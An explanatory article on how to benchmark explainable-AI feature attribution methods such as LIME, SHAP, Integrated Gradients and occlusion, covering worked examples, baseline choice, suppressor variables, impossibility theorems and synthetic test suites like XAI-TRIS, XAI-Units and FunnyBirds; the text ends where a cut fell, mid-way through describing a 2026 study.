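# Benchmarks for AI explanations: how to test whether they are consistent, correct and scalable

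## What does an explanation method produce, and what would a benchmark test?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning research that studies why a model produced the output it did. A model here is a mathematical function fitted to example data. It takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that network traffic is an attack. For traffic, the features might include the number of packets per second. For a photograph they are usually the pixels, and for a text the words.

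An XAI method produces an explanation of such an output, often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its importance to that output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used attributions to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. The attribution for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the training data, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

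That explanation was not very plausible, meaning that it did not look reasonable to a person, but it seems to have been quite faithful, meaning that it accurately described what the model was doing. Explanations have one of these properties without the other often enough that a benchmark has to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately.

Some models need no separate explanation. A person can follow a small decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, by hand. *Interpreting AI for Networking* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) calls such models transparent and contrasts them with opaque ones, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and deep neural networks, which can have billions of parameters. An opaque model has to be explained afterwards by a second procedure, and researchers call the result a post hoc explanation. This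 explanation is separate from the model and usually much simpler, and it can describe the model incorrectly.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a single alarm, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Neither can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters a great deal across all cases may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

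### How the main methods arrive at their numbers

The occlusion score of a feature is the model's output on the full input minus its output with that feature removed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct label at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian dog, that probability dropped sharply, and if a ball was still in view, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so the removed feature is replaced with a reference value called the baseline, which in this case was grey.

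LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, removes many features at once. It generates random variants of the input with some words or image patches missing, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original input. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the results, and the coefficients are the scores. The formula is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original model, in this case only for inputs close to the one being explained. Because the variants are random, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

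Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on them, with features as the players. Let *N* be the set of all *d* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. The score of feature *i* is

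$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference in the large parentheses is the change in output when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before *i* when all *d* features are added in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding it, over all possible orders. The values sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

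Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same amount or more. They named the last condition "consistency", but the word more often refers to agreement between explanations, which is what it means in the rest of this discussion.

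Gradient methods use the model's internals. In a linear model, the weight on each pixel gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that formula are the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed all these derivatives in a single backward pass through the network and drew their sizes as a "saliency map". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the technique but warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

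Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the slope at one point with the slopes along a route. The route is the straight line from a baseline *x*′ (a black image, say) to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), so they divide up a total as Shapley values do, though not always in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values assign half to each input. They concede that preferring one result over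 the other "seems somewhat subjective".

A surrogate decision tree is a global explanation and contains rules instead of scores. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) estimated what typical inputs look like, generated new ones, labelled them with the original model's outputs, and grew a tree from the results, drawing fresh inputs for each branch before splitting it. The usual test of the tree is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues for local surrogates because high fidelity is easier to reach for a small region of a model than for the whole. Even a surrogate with high fidelity may not follow the same decision process as the original, as *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes.

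### Three sets of scores for one alarm

Suppose a network monitor computes an alarm score from two yes-or-no features: a high packet rate (*a*) and an unusual port (*b*). A port is the number that directs traffic to a particular program. The score is 0 with neither feature, 0.2 with only a high packet rate, 0.1 with only an unusual port, and 0.9 with both. An operator sees an alarm at 0.9 and wants to know how much each feature contributed to the score.

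The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the packet rate first raises the score from 0 to 0.2, and adding it after the port raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. These increases of 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5. The port's increases are 0.1 and 0.7, which average to 0.4.

Occlusion starts from the full alarm and removes one feature at a time. Removing the high packet rate lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8, and removing only the unusual port lowers it to 0.2, a drop of 0.7.

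A LIME-style linear fit gives yet another result. If the actual alarm has a weight of 1, the two cases with one feature missing have ½ each, and the case with neither feature has ¼, then the best-fitting coefficients are 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights on all four cases, they are 0.5 and 0.4, so the result depends on weights that the user chooses.

| Method | High packet rate (*a*) | Unusual port (*b*) | Sum |
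|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Weighted linear fit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

All the rows are calculated correctly. They differ because 0.6 of the alarm score appears only when both features are present, and no single fact about the model determines how to divide it between them. Occlusion assigns the full 0.6 to each feature, so its scores add up to more than the alarm score. The Shapley calculation splits the 0.6 equally. An operator who wants to know what would happen if the packet rate alone returned to normal needs the 0.8, while someone who needs shares that add up to the total needs the 0.5.

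Changing the baseline also changes the scores, even when the model and its output stay fixed, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show with a similar two-feature model in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. On a busy server, where a high packet rate is normal, a sensible baseline for the alarm would be *a* = 1, *b* = 0. The packet rate then scores 0, and the port gets all of the remaining 0.7.

### Correctness, consistency and scalability

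If several sets of numbers can each be correct by their own definition, a benchmark has to specify what it tests. Zhang and colleagues asked for benchmarks of three properties that are easy to confuse.

An explanation is correct if its claim is true. The claim may be about the model ("without the high packet rate, this score would drop by 0.8") or about the data ("high packet rates are a sign of attack"). Because models can learn false patterns, a claim about the model can be true even when the related claim about the data is false, so a test has to specify which kind of claim it checks.

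Consistency is agreement between explanations that should agree, such as explanations from two runs on the same alarm or explanations of two nearly identical alarms. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses "consistency" only for repeated runs and "continuity" for similar inputs.

Scalability is how the computing resources that explanations need, and the quality of those explanations, change as the number of features, the size of the model or the number of cases grows. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a 1,000-tree random forest, and around ten minutes to explain one from an image network.

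A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2, the output is 1 and only the input can account for it, but the gradient is 0. A plain gradient method returns this 0 every time and needs only one backward pass, so it is consistent and takes little compute. The 0 is accurate as the local slope but wrong as a measure of the input's contribution. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, returns 1.

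The decision trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted have a different weakness, which is that they vary from one extraction to the next. In predicting diabetes risk, the trees matched the original random forest's outputs better than trees from two competing methods did. The researchers then extracted ten trees from the forest and compared them in pairs, node by node. With 2,000 sampled inputs per split, only 52% of corresponding nodes were identical on average, and with 20,000, 67% were. Two doctors with different trees could therefore read quite different rules for the same model, and measuring only how well the trees match the forest's outputs would not detect this.

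Exact Shapley values are correct by their own definition and identical on every run, but their formula sums over subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, passing a billion at 30 features.

### Metrics, benchmarks and tests with people

A metric is a formula that turns one property of an explanation into a score. For the alarm, one possible metric is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the output they should account for. This gap is 0 for Shapley values and 0.6 for occlusion. Another is the gap between each attribution and the actual drop in output when that feature is removed. This gap is 0 for occlusion and 0.3 on both features for Shapley values. Each method scores perfectly on the metric that restates its definition. Sarpong and Commey make this point about the first metric, noting that methods whose attributions sum correctly by construction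 pass it trivially.

A benchmark specifies the data and the model as well as a metric's formula, so that two research groups can compare their results. An evaluation suite combines a fixed set of data, models and metrics with rules for running the comparison, such as which baseline to use. There are many more metrics than agreed ways of using them. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but concluded that the field has no standard evaluation protocol.

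All of these tests can run without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), called such tests functionally grounded and distinguished them from two kinds that involve people. Human-grounded tests give participants a simplified task, while application-grounded tests have real users work with the explanation in their actual jobs. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, had 46 graduate students answer questions about extracted trees and other forms of explanation, and found the trees at least as easy to use.

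Tests with people are the only direct way to find out whether an explanation helps anyone, but they are poor at detecting whether it is faithful to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty. For example, a reader who saw LIME give "Posting" as evidence of atheism could have blamed LIME as easily as the classifier. The evidence against the classifier came from counting how often the word appeared in the training data.

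## Why is there no agreed ground truth for feature attributions?

Researchers test an image classifier by comparing its outputs with labels that people wrote beforehand. No such labels exist for attributions. A dataset may record that a photograph shows a dog, but not how much each pixel contributed to a network's decision.

More data would solve only part of the problem. The alarm model above consists of four known numbers, yet three methods gave three different sets of scores for it. "How important is this feature?" does not specify a calculation, so a reference answer requires a more precise question.

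### The world and the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". One is the set of features responsible for the label in the data-generating process, which is used to check claims about the data. The other is the set of features that influence the model's output, which is used to check claims about the model.

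What produced a label and what influenced the model's output are hard to establish for different reasons. Researchers rarely know how real data came about, so they rarely know what produced the labels. They can run any number of experiments on the model, but they have to decide which experiment measures a feature's influence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose to explain the model and, as occlusion does, define a component's importance as the change in output when that component is removed. This definition is reasonable, but others are possible, and it favours occlusion over Shapley values.

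### One known model, two rankings

The reference point also has to be chosen, and it can change the answer even when the methods agree. Suppose a monitor computes a risk score for a machine as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$$

where *x*₁ is the number of failed logins in the last minute and *x*₂ is the number of new connections. The machine currently has 3 failed logins and 5 new connections, so its score is 11.

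For a linear model like this one, each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for one common form of Shapley values, with the feature's average value as the baseline. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients give the same result if they use the same baseline, because the slopes are constant and the features do not interact.

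| Baseline | Failed logins | New connections | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), an idle machine | 2 × (3 − 0) = 6 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 11 |
| (2, 1), this machine's usual activity | 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 |

Failed logins contribute more when the baseline is an idle machine, and new connections contribute more when the baseline is the machine's own usual activity. Both rankings are correct, and studying the model further could not single out one as the real one. The first explains why the score is 11 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is 11 instead of 5.

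Sarpong and Commey therefore regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. They count it as a failure only if researchers do not report which baseline they used, or if they present the attribution as the only valid one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it "states the question being asked", but notes that choosing one can be difficult. For a weather model, the baseline might be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same set. An overall average may be a state of the atmosphere that never occurs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the scores of some evaluation metrics also depend on a baseline.

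### Features that help without being informative

The two kinds of ground truth can differ even for a perfect model, one that has learned exactly the right relationship, because of what statisticians call suppressor variables.

Suppose a monitor has to estimate *z*, the time a server takes to process a request, but cannot observe it directly. It can measure the total response time, *x*₁ = *z* + *d*, where *d* is the delay on the network path, and it can measure the path delay separately, *x*₂ = *d*, by probing an idle machine next to the server. If path delay and processing time vary independently, *x*₂ alone gives no information about *z*. But the best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers *z* exactly. The path delay is called a suppressor because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

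Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use the same pair of equations in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They point out that the model's weights, 1 and −1, make the two features appear to contribute equally, although only one contains the signal.

Attributions have the same problem. Suppose processing and path delay each average 20 milliseconds, so the baseline is *x*₁ = 40 and *x*₂ = 20. On one request, processing takes 35 milliseconds and the path adds 50, so *x*₁ = 85 and *x*₂ = 50. The model correctly outputs 35, which is 15 above average. The contributions are +45 for the response time and −30 for the path delay. An operator could easily read the −30 as evidence that the slow path was related to the server's processing time.

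Suppressors also occur outside constructed examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age then affects the prediction without being associated with the disease. *Feature salience* (2026) calls it a widespread misunderstanding that models with many inputs use only informative features.

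*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived formulas for how various methods behave in a simple case of this kind. Several cannot give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and SHAP among these.

The methods that avoid the problem use the correlations in the training data. One of these, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the server example, the output equals *z*, which varies with *x*₁ but not with the path delay *x*₂, so the path delay scores zero.

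### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

Haufe and colleagues argue that XAI needs formal definitions of correctness, which its methods lack because researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They give the example of LIME, whose inventors never defined which features were correct to highlight, so in effect the importance it is supposed to measure is whatever it computes.

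Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should assign importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They consider it necessary for most of the purposes people use XAI for, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, finding new scientific relationships, or deciding what to change in the world. If a method lacks this property, a doctor who sees age highlighted may reject a sound model, and a biologist may spend months on a gene that only corrects for noise in another measurement.

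Haufe and colleagues' hiring example is harder to dismiss as a careless reading. If an attribution shows that a model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the model may be discriminating, or it may be using that feature to remove the influence of sex from the other features. A regulator would want to treat these cases very differently, but the attribution does not distinguish them. Haufe and colleagues want developers to start from what a particular user needs to know, formalize it as a problem, and only then design a method and test it against known answers. They expect this to produce several definitions of correctness instead of one.

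The main reply is that an explanation of a model should describe the model, including any suppressors it uses. If the path probe in the server example breaks and reports 0, the estimate for that request jumps from 35 to 85 milliseconds. An engineer responsible for the monitor needs to know that the estimate depends on the probe, and a score of zero for *x*₂ would hide this.

Chen and colleagues made a version of this argument before Haufe and colleagues published theirs. Chen's group compared two ways of calculating Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in "absent" features. The interventional version draws the missing values without regard to the features that are present, while the observational version uses values that are likely given those features. In a linear model of mortality that did not include body mass index, the interventional version gave body mass index no importance.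 The observational version gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model used.

Neither version was better for every purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked the features for each applicant, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, in order of rank. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster, as expected, since changing a feature the model ignores has no effect. They then used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the model had used only some of the genes in correlated groups and the observational version spread the credit across each group.

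Chen and colleagues conclude that applicants need attributions that are "true to the model" and biologists need ones that are "true to the data". But even observational Shapley values do not meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement. In the server example, learning the path delay changes the expected output even when the response time is already known, so the path delay receives some credit.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing a feature". If the network path becomes 10 milliseconds slower, both measurements rise by 10 and the model's output stays the same. If someone raises only the *x*₂ entry in the model's input by 10, the output falls by 10. Haufe and colleagues mean the first kind of change when they write that intervening on a suppressor like *x*₂ would not affect the model's output. Most attribution methods simulate the second. Both statements about the server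 model are true, and a benchmark could check either one.

The pragmatic position is that imperfect methods are still worth using. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the blog Mindful Modeler, warns against "explainability perfectionism" and points out that SHAP values for a linear model reproduce its coefficients. This is reassuring if the aim is to describe the model's formula, but Haufe and colleagues object to it because a suppressor has a nonzero coefficient.

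An example from Gjølbye and colleagues also shows a problem with the statistical association property. The label depends on whether two hidden signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, have the same sign. The model's inputs are *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and the suppressor *x*₃ = *d*. LIME, plain gradients and an approximation of Shapley values all gave *x*₃ substantial importance. PatternLocal, Gjølbye and colleagues' extension of the Pattern method to non-linear models, gave it almost none.

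However, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are also unrelated to the label when taken one at a time, because knowing the sign of one signal does not help anyone guess whether the other matches it. Read literally, the property would rule out giving importance to any of the three features, although together they determine the label. It therefore works as a test of claims about single features but not as a general definition of importance, and researchers looking for interactions between genes would need something else.

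PatternLocal combines the two positions. It measures how features vary with the output of a simple local imitation of the model rather than with the true label, because using the label would "explain the task, not the model", as Gjølbye and colleagues put it. For the server, this score would correctly indicate which measurement carries the signal in the model's output, but it would not show what happens when the probe fails.

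### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even if everyone agreed that attributions should explain the model, attributions might not answer users' questions about it. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied whether a user can infer from attributions how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly.

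The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are many). A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

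The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour close to the input does not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The second assumption is that the baseline is not confined to the small region the user is asking about.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

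- Model A outputs *x*, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at *x* = 1 and continuing down.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. They have only one feature, so completeness forces its attribution to be 1 in both models. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B. Any rule that uses the attribution to infer whether the output rises or falls must give the same result for both models, so it does no better than a coin flip. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

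Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to algorithmic recourse (telling a person what to change to get a different decision) and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. The earlier network whose output levels off at 1 shows the difficulty for recourse. Integrated Gradients gives its input a score of 1, but a small change to that input would not alter the output.

The theorems show that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain tasks when the user has no other information about the model. They do not show that such methods fail on every network, and they do not cover methods that are not complete, such as occlusion, which may still fail. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorems, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore too broad.

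If the model is known to be linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and the attributions still reveal it. A gradient also correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can run the model directly, for instance on many inputs with slightly different packet rates, and record the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the task is defined concretely, repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods. This supports Haufe and colleagues' call to define the problem first, even though the question here is only about the model.

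Other theorems show that explanations can be uninformative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions that the model might be. They proved that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. They also derived conditions under which explanations become informative. A user therefore learns more from an attribution if they already know something about how complicated the model can be.

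*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a problem that arises even for very simple functions, when a group of correlated features acts together but the method must give each feature a separate score. It proposes scoring groups as well. For the alarm, the packet rate could get 0.2, the port 0.1 and their combination 0.6, so the 0.6 does not have to be divided between the two features.

Correlated features also create a conflict between faithfulness and stability. Suppose packets per second and bytes per second are almost perfectly correlated. One training run might produce a model that relies on packets, and another might produce an equally accurate model that relies on bytes. A faithful ranking has to put packets first for one model and bytes first for the other, so it can't stay the same across both, as stability requires. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that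 no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. One way to avoid the conflict is to declare the two features tied.

### Why human annotations do not settle the question

People can label explanations as they label photographs, though these labels may be a less reliable ground truth. An annotator could draw a box around the dog in a photograph or underline the words that justify a text's classification, and a benchmark could score each attribution by its overlap with these marks.

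Such a score measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Annotators mark the words they would use themselves, or those they think a model should use. For the newsgroup classifier, they would presumably have underlined words about religion, so an explanation that wrongly highlighted "God" would have scored higher than one that correctly highlighted "Posting".

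The problem is worst when the model is wrong, because an explanation should then show what misled the model, while human marks indicate the evidence for the correct answer. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, because they may reveal an implausible mechanism in the model. Haufe and colleagues also note that a model may use a real statistical pattern in the data that experts do not know about, so an expert could reject a correct explanation.

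Measuring whether explanations help people perform a task does not provide a ground truth either, because false explanations can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

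Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They consider searching for more counterexamples unproductive, and instead propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

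## Can tests with known answers be built?

Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal still needs a reference to measure against, so researchers build artificial cases in which they control enough of the process to determine that reference. Some plant the informative features in the data. Others set a model's weights by hand, or train a model in the usual way but make sure they can remove parts of its input cleanly.

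### Planting the signal in the data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid shapes in noise. Their images are 64 pixels on each side and contain tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from the game Tetris. The model has to tell a T from an L. For the simplest task, a program picks one of the two classes at random, draws a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, softens its edges, and mixes it with background noise:

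$$\text{image} = \alpha \times \text{shape} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{noise}$$

The weight *α* sets how visible the shape is. The shape's pixels are the reference answer, so an ideal explanation assigns all importance to them. In this task the reference covers both positions, because a missing T at the top left is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

A linear model cannot solve the other three tasks. In one, the shape multiplies the noise instead of adding to it, and in another, the shape moves and rotates from image to image. In the third, called XOR, every image contains both shapes, each either added to or subtracted from the background. The class depends on whether the two signs match, so neither shape alone predicts the class. Clark's group therefore counts a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the label or linked to it by the way the data were constructed.

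Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and real photographs. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. This creates suppressors, which are pixels next to the shape that a model can use to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it.

Clark and colleagues trained up to three kinds of model on each of the 12 resulting datasets and ran 16 attribution methods on them. One of their metrics, the earth mover's distance, is the work needed to move the importance, like sand lying on the pixels, until it covers the reference evenly. Another, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the importance that lies on reference pixels. It allows for models that need only part of the shape. If the model decides from one block of the T and the explanation marks only that block, the score is still a perfect 1.

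For comparison, the researchers also scored four "explanations" that ignore the model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers, and the image itself. Many of the real methods did not clearly beat these. On backgrounds of smoothed noise, one of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, outperformed nearly all the real methods on both the moving shapes and the XOR task. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as one would expect if they give importance to suppressors. No method was best in every case, and models of similar accuracy produced very different explanations.

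An edge filter never uses the model, so it cannot be faithful to it, and its success must come partly from the images. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute that success to the sharp outlines of the shapes. Clark and colleagues advise taking the results for moving shapes "with a pinch of salt", because those shapes had to be very visible for the models to learn the task. On independent noise, *α* was 0.575 for the moving shapes and 0.03 in the simplest task. Still, if a method scores no better than an edge filter, its score is no evidence that it has extracted anything from the model.

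The reference answer in XAI-TRIS describes the data rather than the model. On a smoothed background, a good model has reason to use pixels outside the shape as suppressors, and a faithful explanation would lose points for showing them. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation method misdescribed the model or that it correctly described a model that uses suppressors.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) turned these datasets into a prototype of a public competition, planned to run on servers of Germany's national metrology institute. A researcher downloads training data and an already trained model, writes an explanation method, and uploads the code. The platform runs the code on hidden test images, scores the results against hidden reference answers, and posts the scores on a leaderboard. Without a supplied model, two methods could get different scores merely because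 their inventors had trained different networks.

The group also planned to include brain scans of healthy adults with artificial lesions added, where the task is to tell round lesions from irregular ones. But EXACT has the same ambiguity as its source. Clark and colleagues write that the supplied model should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but acknowledge that in practice models also use suppressors.

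### Setting the model's weights by hand

Researchers can build a model with known behaviour by setting its weights themselves. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this to give each neural network one known kind of behaviour, and they pair the networks with small synthetic datasets. They compare these pairs to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small piece of a program at a time.

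One of these tests concerns interaction, using a model in which a switch *c* changes the weight on an ordinary feature *x*. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is young or old. Suppose the weight is 1 when the switch is off (*c* = 0) and 3 when it is on (*c* = 1). With *x* = 2 and the switch on, the output is 6.

The package gets the reference answer by setting the features to 0 one at a time, starting with *x*. Setting *x* to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 0, so *x* scores 6. Turning off the switch *c* then changes nothing, so *c* scores 0. If *c* is turned off first, the output drops from 6 to 2, so *c* scores 4 and *x* scores the remaining 2. Shapley values average each feature's scores over the two orders.

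| Feature | Reference (*x* removed first) | Switch removed first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| *c* | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Exact Shapley values therefore fail this test even when they are calculated correctly. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients matched the reference on the hand-set interaction models, with a mean squared error of 0.000, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.073. Even when every weight is known, the reference depends on a convention about the order of features, and the package does not use the same convention throughout. In its test of conflicting features, where a switch cancels another feature's effect, the switch goes first.

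The second test does reveal a weakness that does not depend on the order. Suppose *x* would add 2 to the output, but the switch cancels it. The reference gives *x* a score of 2 and the switch −2. Shapley values are 1 and −1, which still show two opposing effects. In the hand-set network, the cancellation makes the slopes zero, so gradient methods give both features a score of 0, which hides the opposing effects.

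The same test can distinguish errors caused by a method's definition from errors in its calculation. On the conflict models, the sampling method had an error of 0.055, while KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear formula, had an error of 0.470. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so most of this gap probably comes from poor estimation.

The clearest success of XAI-Units was finding a fault in Captum, a popular library of explanation methods. In one test, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no importance. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline back through the network, should pass this test easily, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step at a different point from the one the original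 DeepLIFT paper recommends. When they applied it as recommended, the error fell to 0. This result doesn't depend on how importance is defined, because the features have no effect on the probabilities.

### Removing parts of the input cleanly

Hand-set networks are small and unlike the ones people use. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead trained ordinary image networks and measured how important each part of a picture was by removing it.

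Tests with known answers are hard to build from normal photographs. If a researcher paints a grey square over a bird's beak, the network receives a picture unlike any it was trained on (an out-of-distribution input). If its output then changes, the cause may be the missing beak or the unfamiliar square.

Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the birds with a computer. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail. These parts come in several variants that allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The program can redraw the same scene without the beak, for example, showing whatever was behind it. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen such pictures. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label counts all of them as equally valid.

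The reference importance of the beak is then its occlusion score for the correct species, calculated from the pictures with and without a beak. Hesse and colleagues add up each method's attributions within each part, rank the five parts, and compare this ranking with the reference ranking. Unlike the reference in XAI-TRIS, this one describes the model, so if a network ignores beaks, their reference importance is zero even though they help to define the species.

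Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter, however. Suppose a network can recognize a species from either its beak or its tail. Removing either one alone changes little, so both appear unimportant even though the network needs one of them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. In other tests, they remove every part that an explanation marks as important, or keep only those parts, and check whether the network's answer changes.

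All 24 tested combinations of network and explanation method were weak at ranking the parts, even though many found the important areas of the image. The order of the methods, from best to worst, also changed from one network to another.

In FunnyBirds, removing parts cleanly works only for networks trained on incomplete birds. Most image networks have not had this training, and the training could itself change what a network learns, for example by making it rely less on any single part. A FunnyBirds score therefore describes how an explanation method performs on networks that can handle missing parts.

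### One design, three kinds of data

The broadest recent test of this type is the September 2026 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which extended the FunnyBirds approach beyond colour images and tested nine methods. The five already introduced are LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. RISE covers the input with random masks and scores each region by how the output behaves when that region is visible. LORE generates inputs similar to the one being explained and derives rules from them. T-SHAP, whose two variants the study counts separately, calculates Shapley values for stretches of a time series.

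They made the reference scores as follows:

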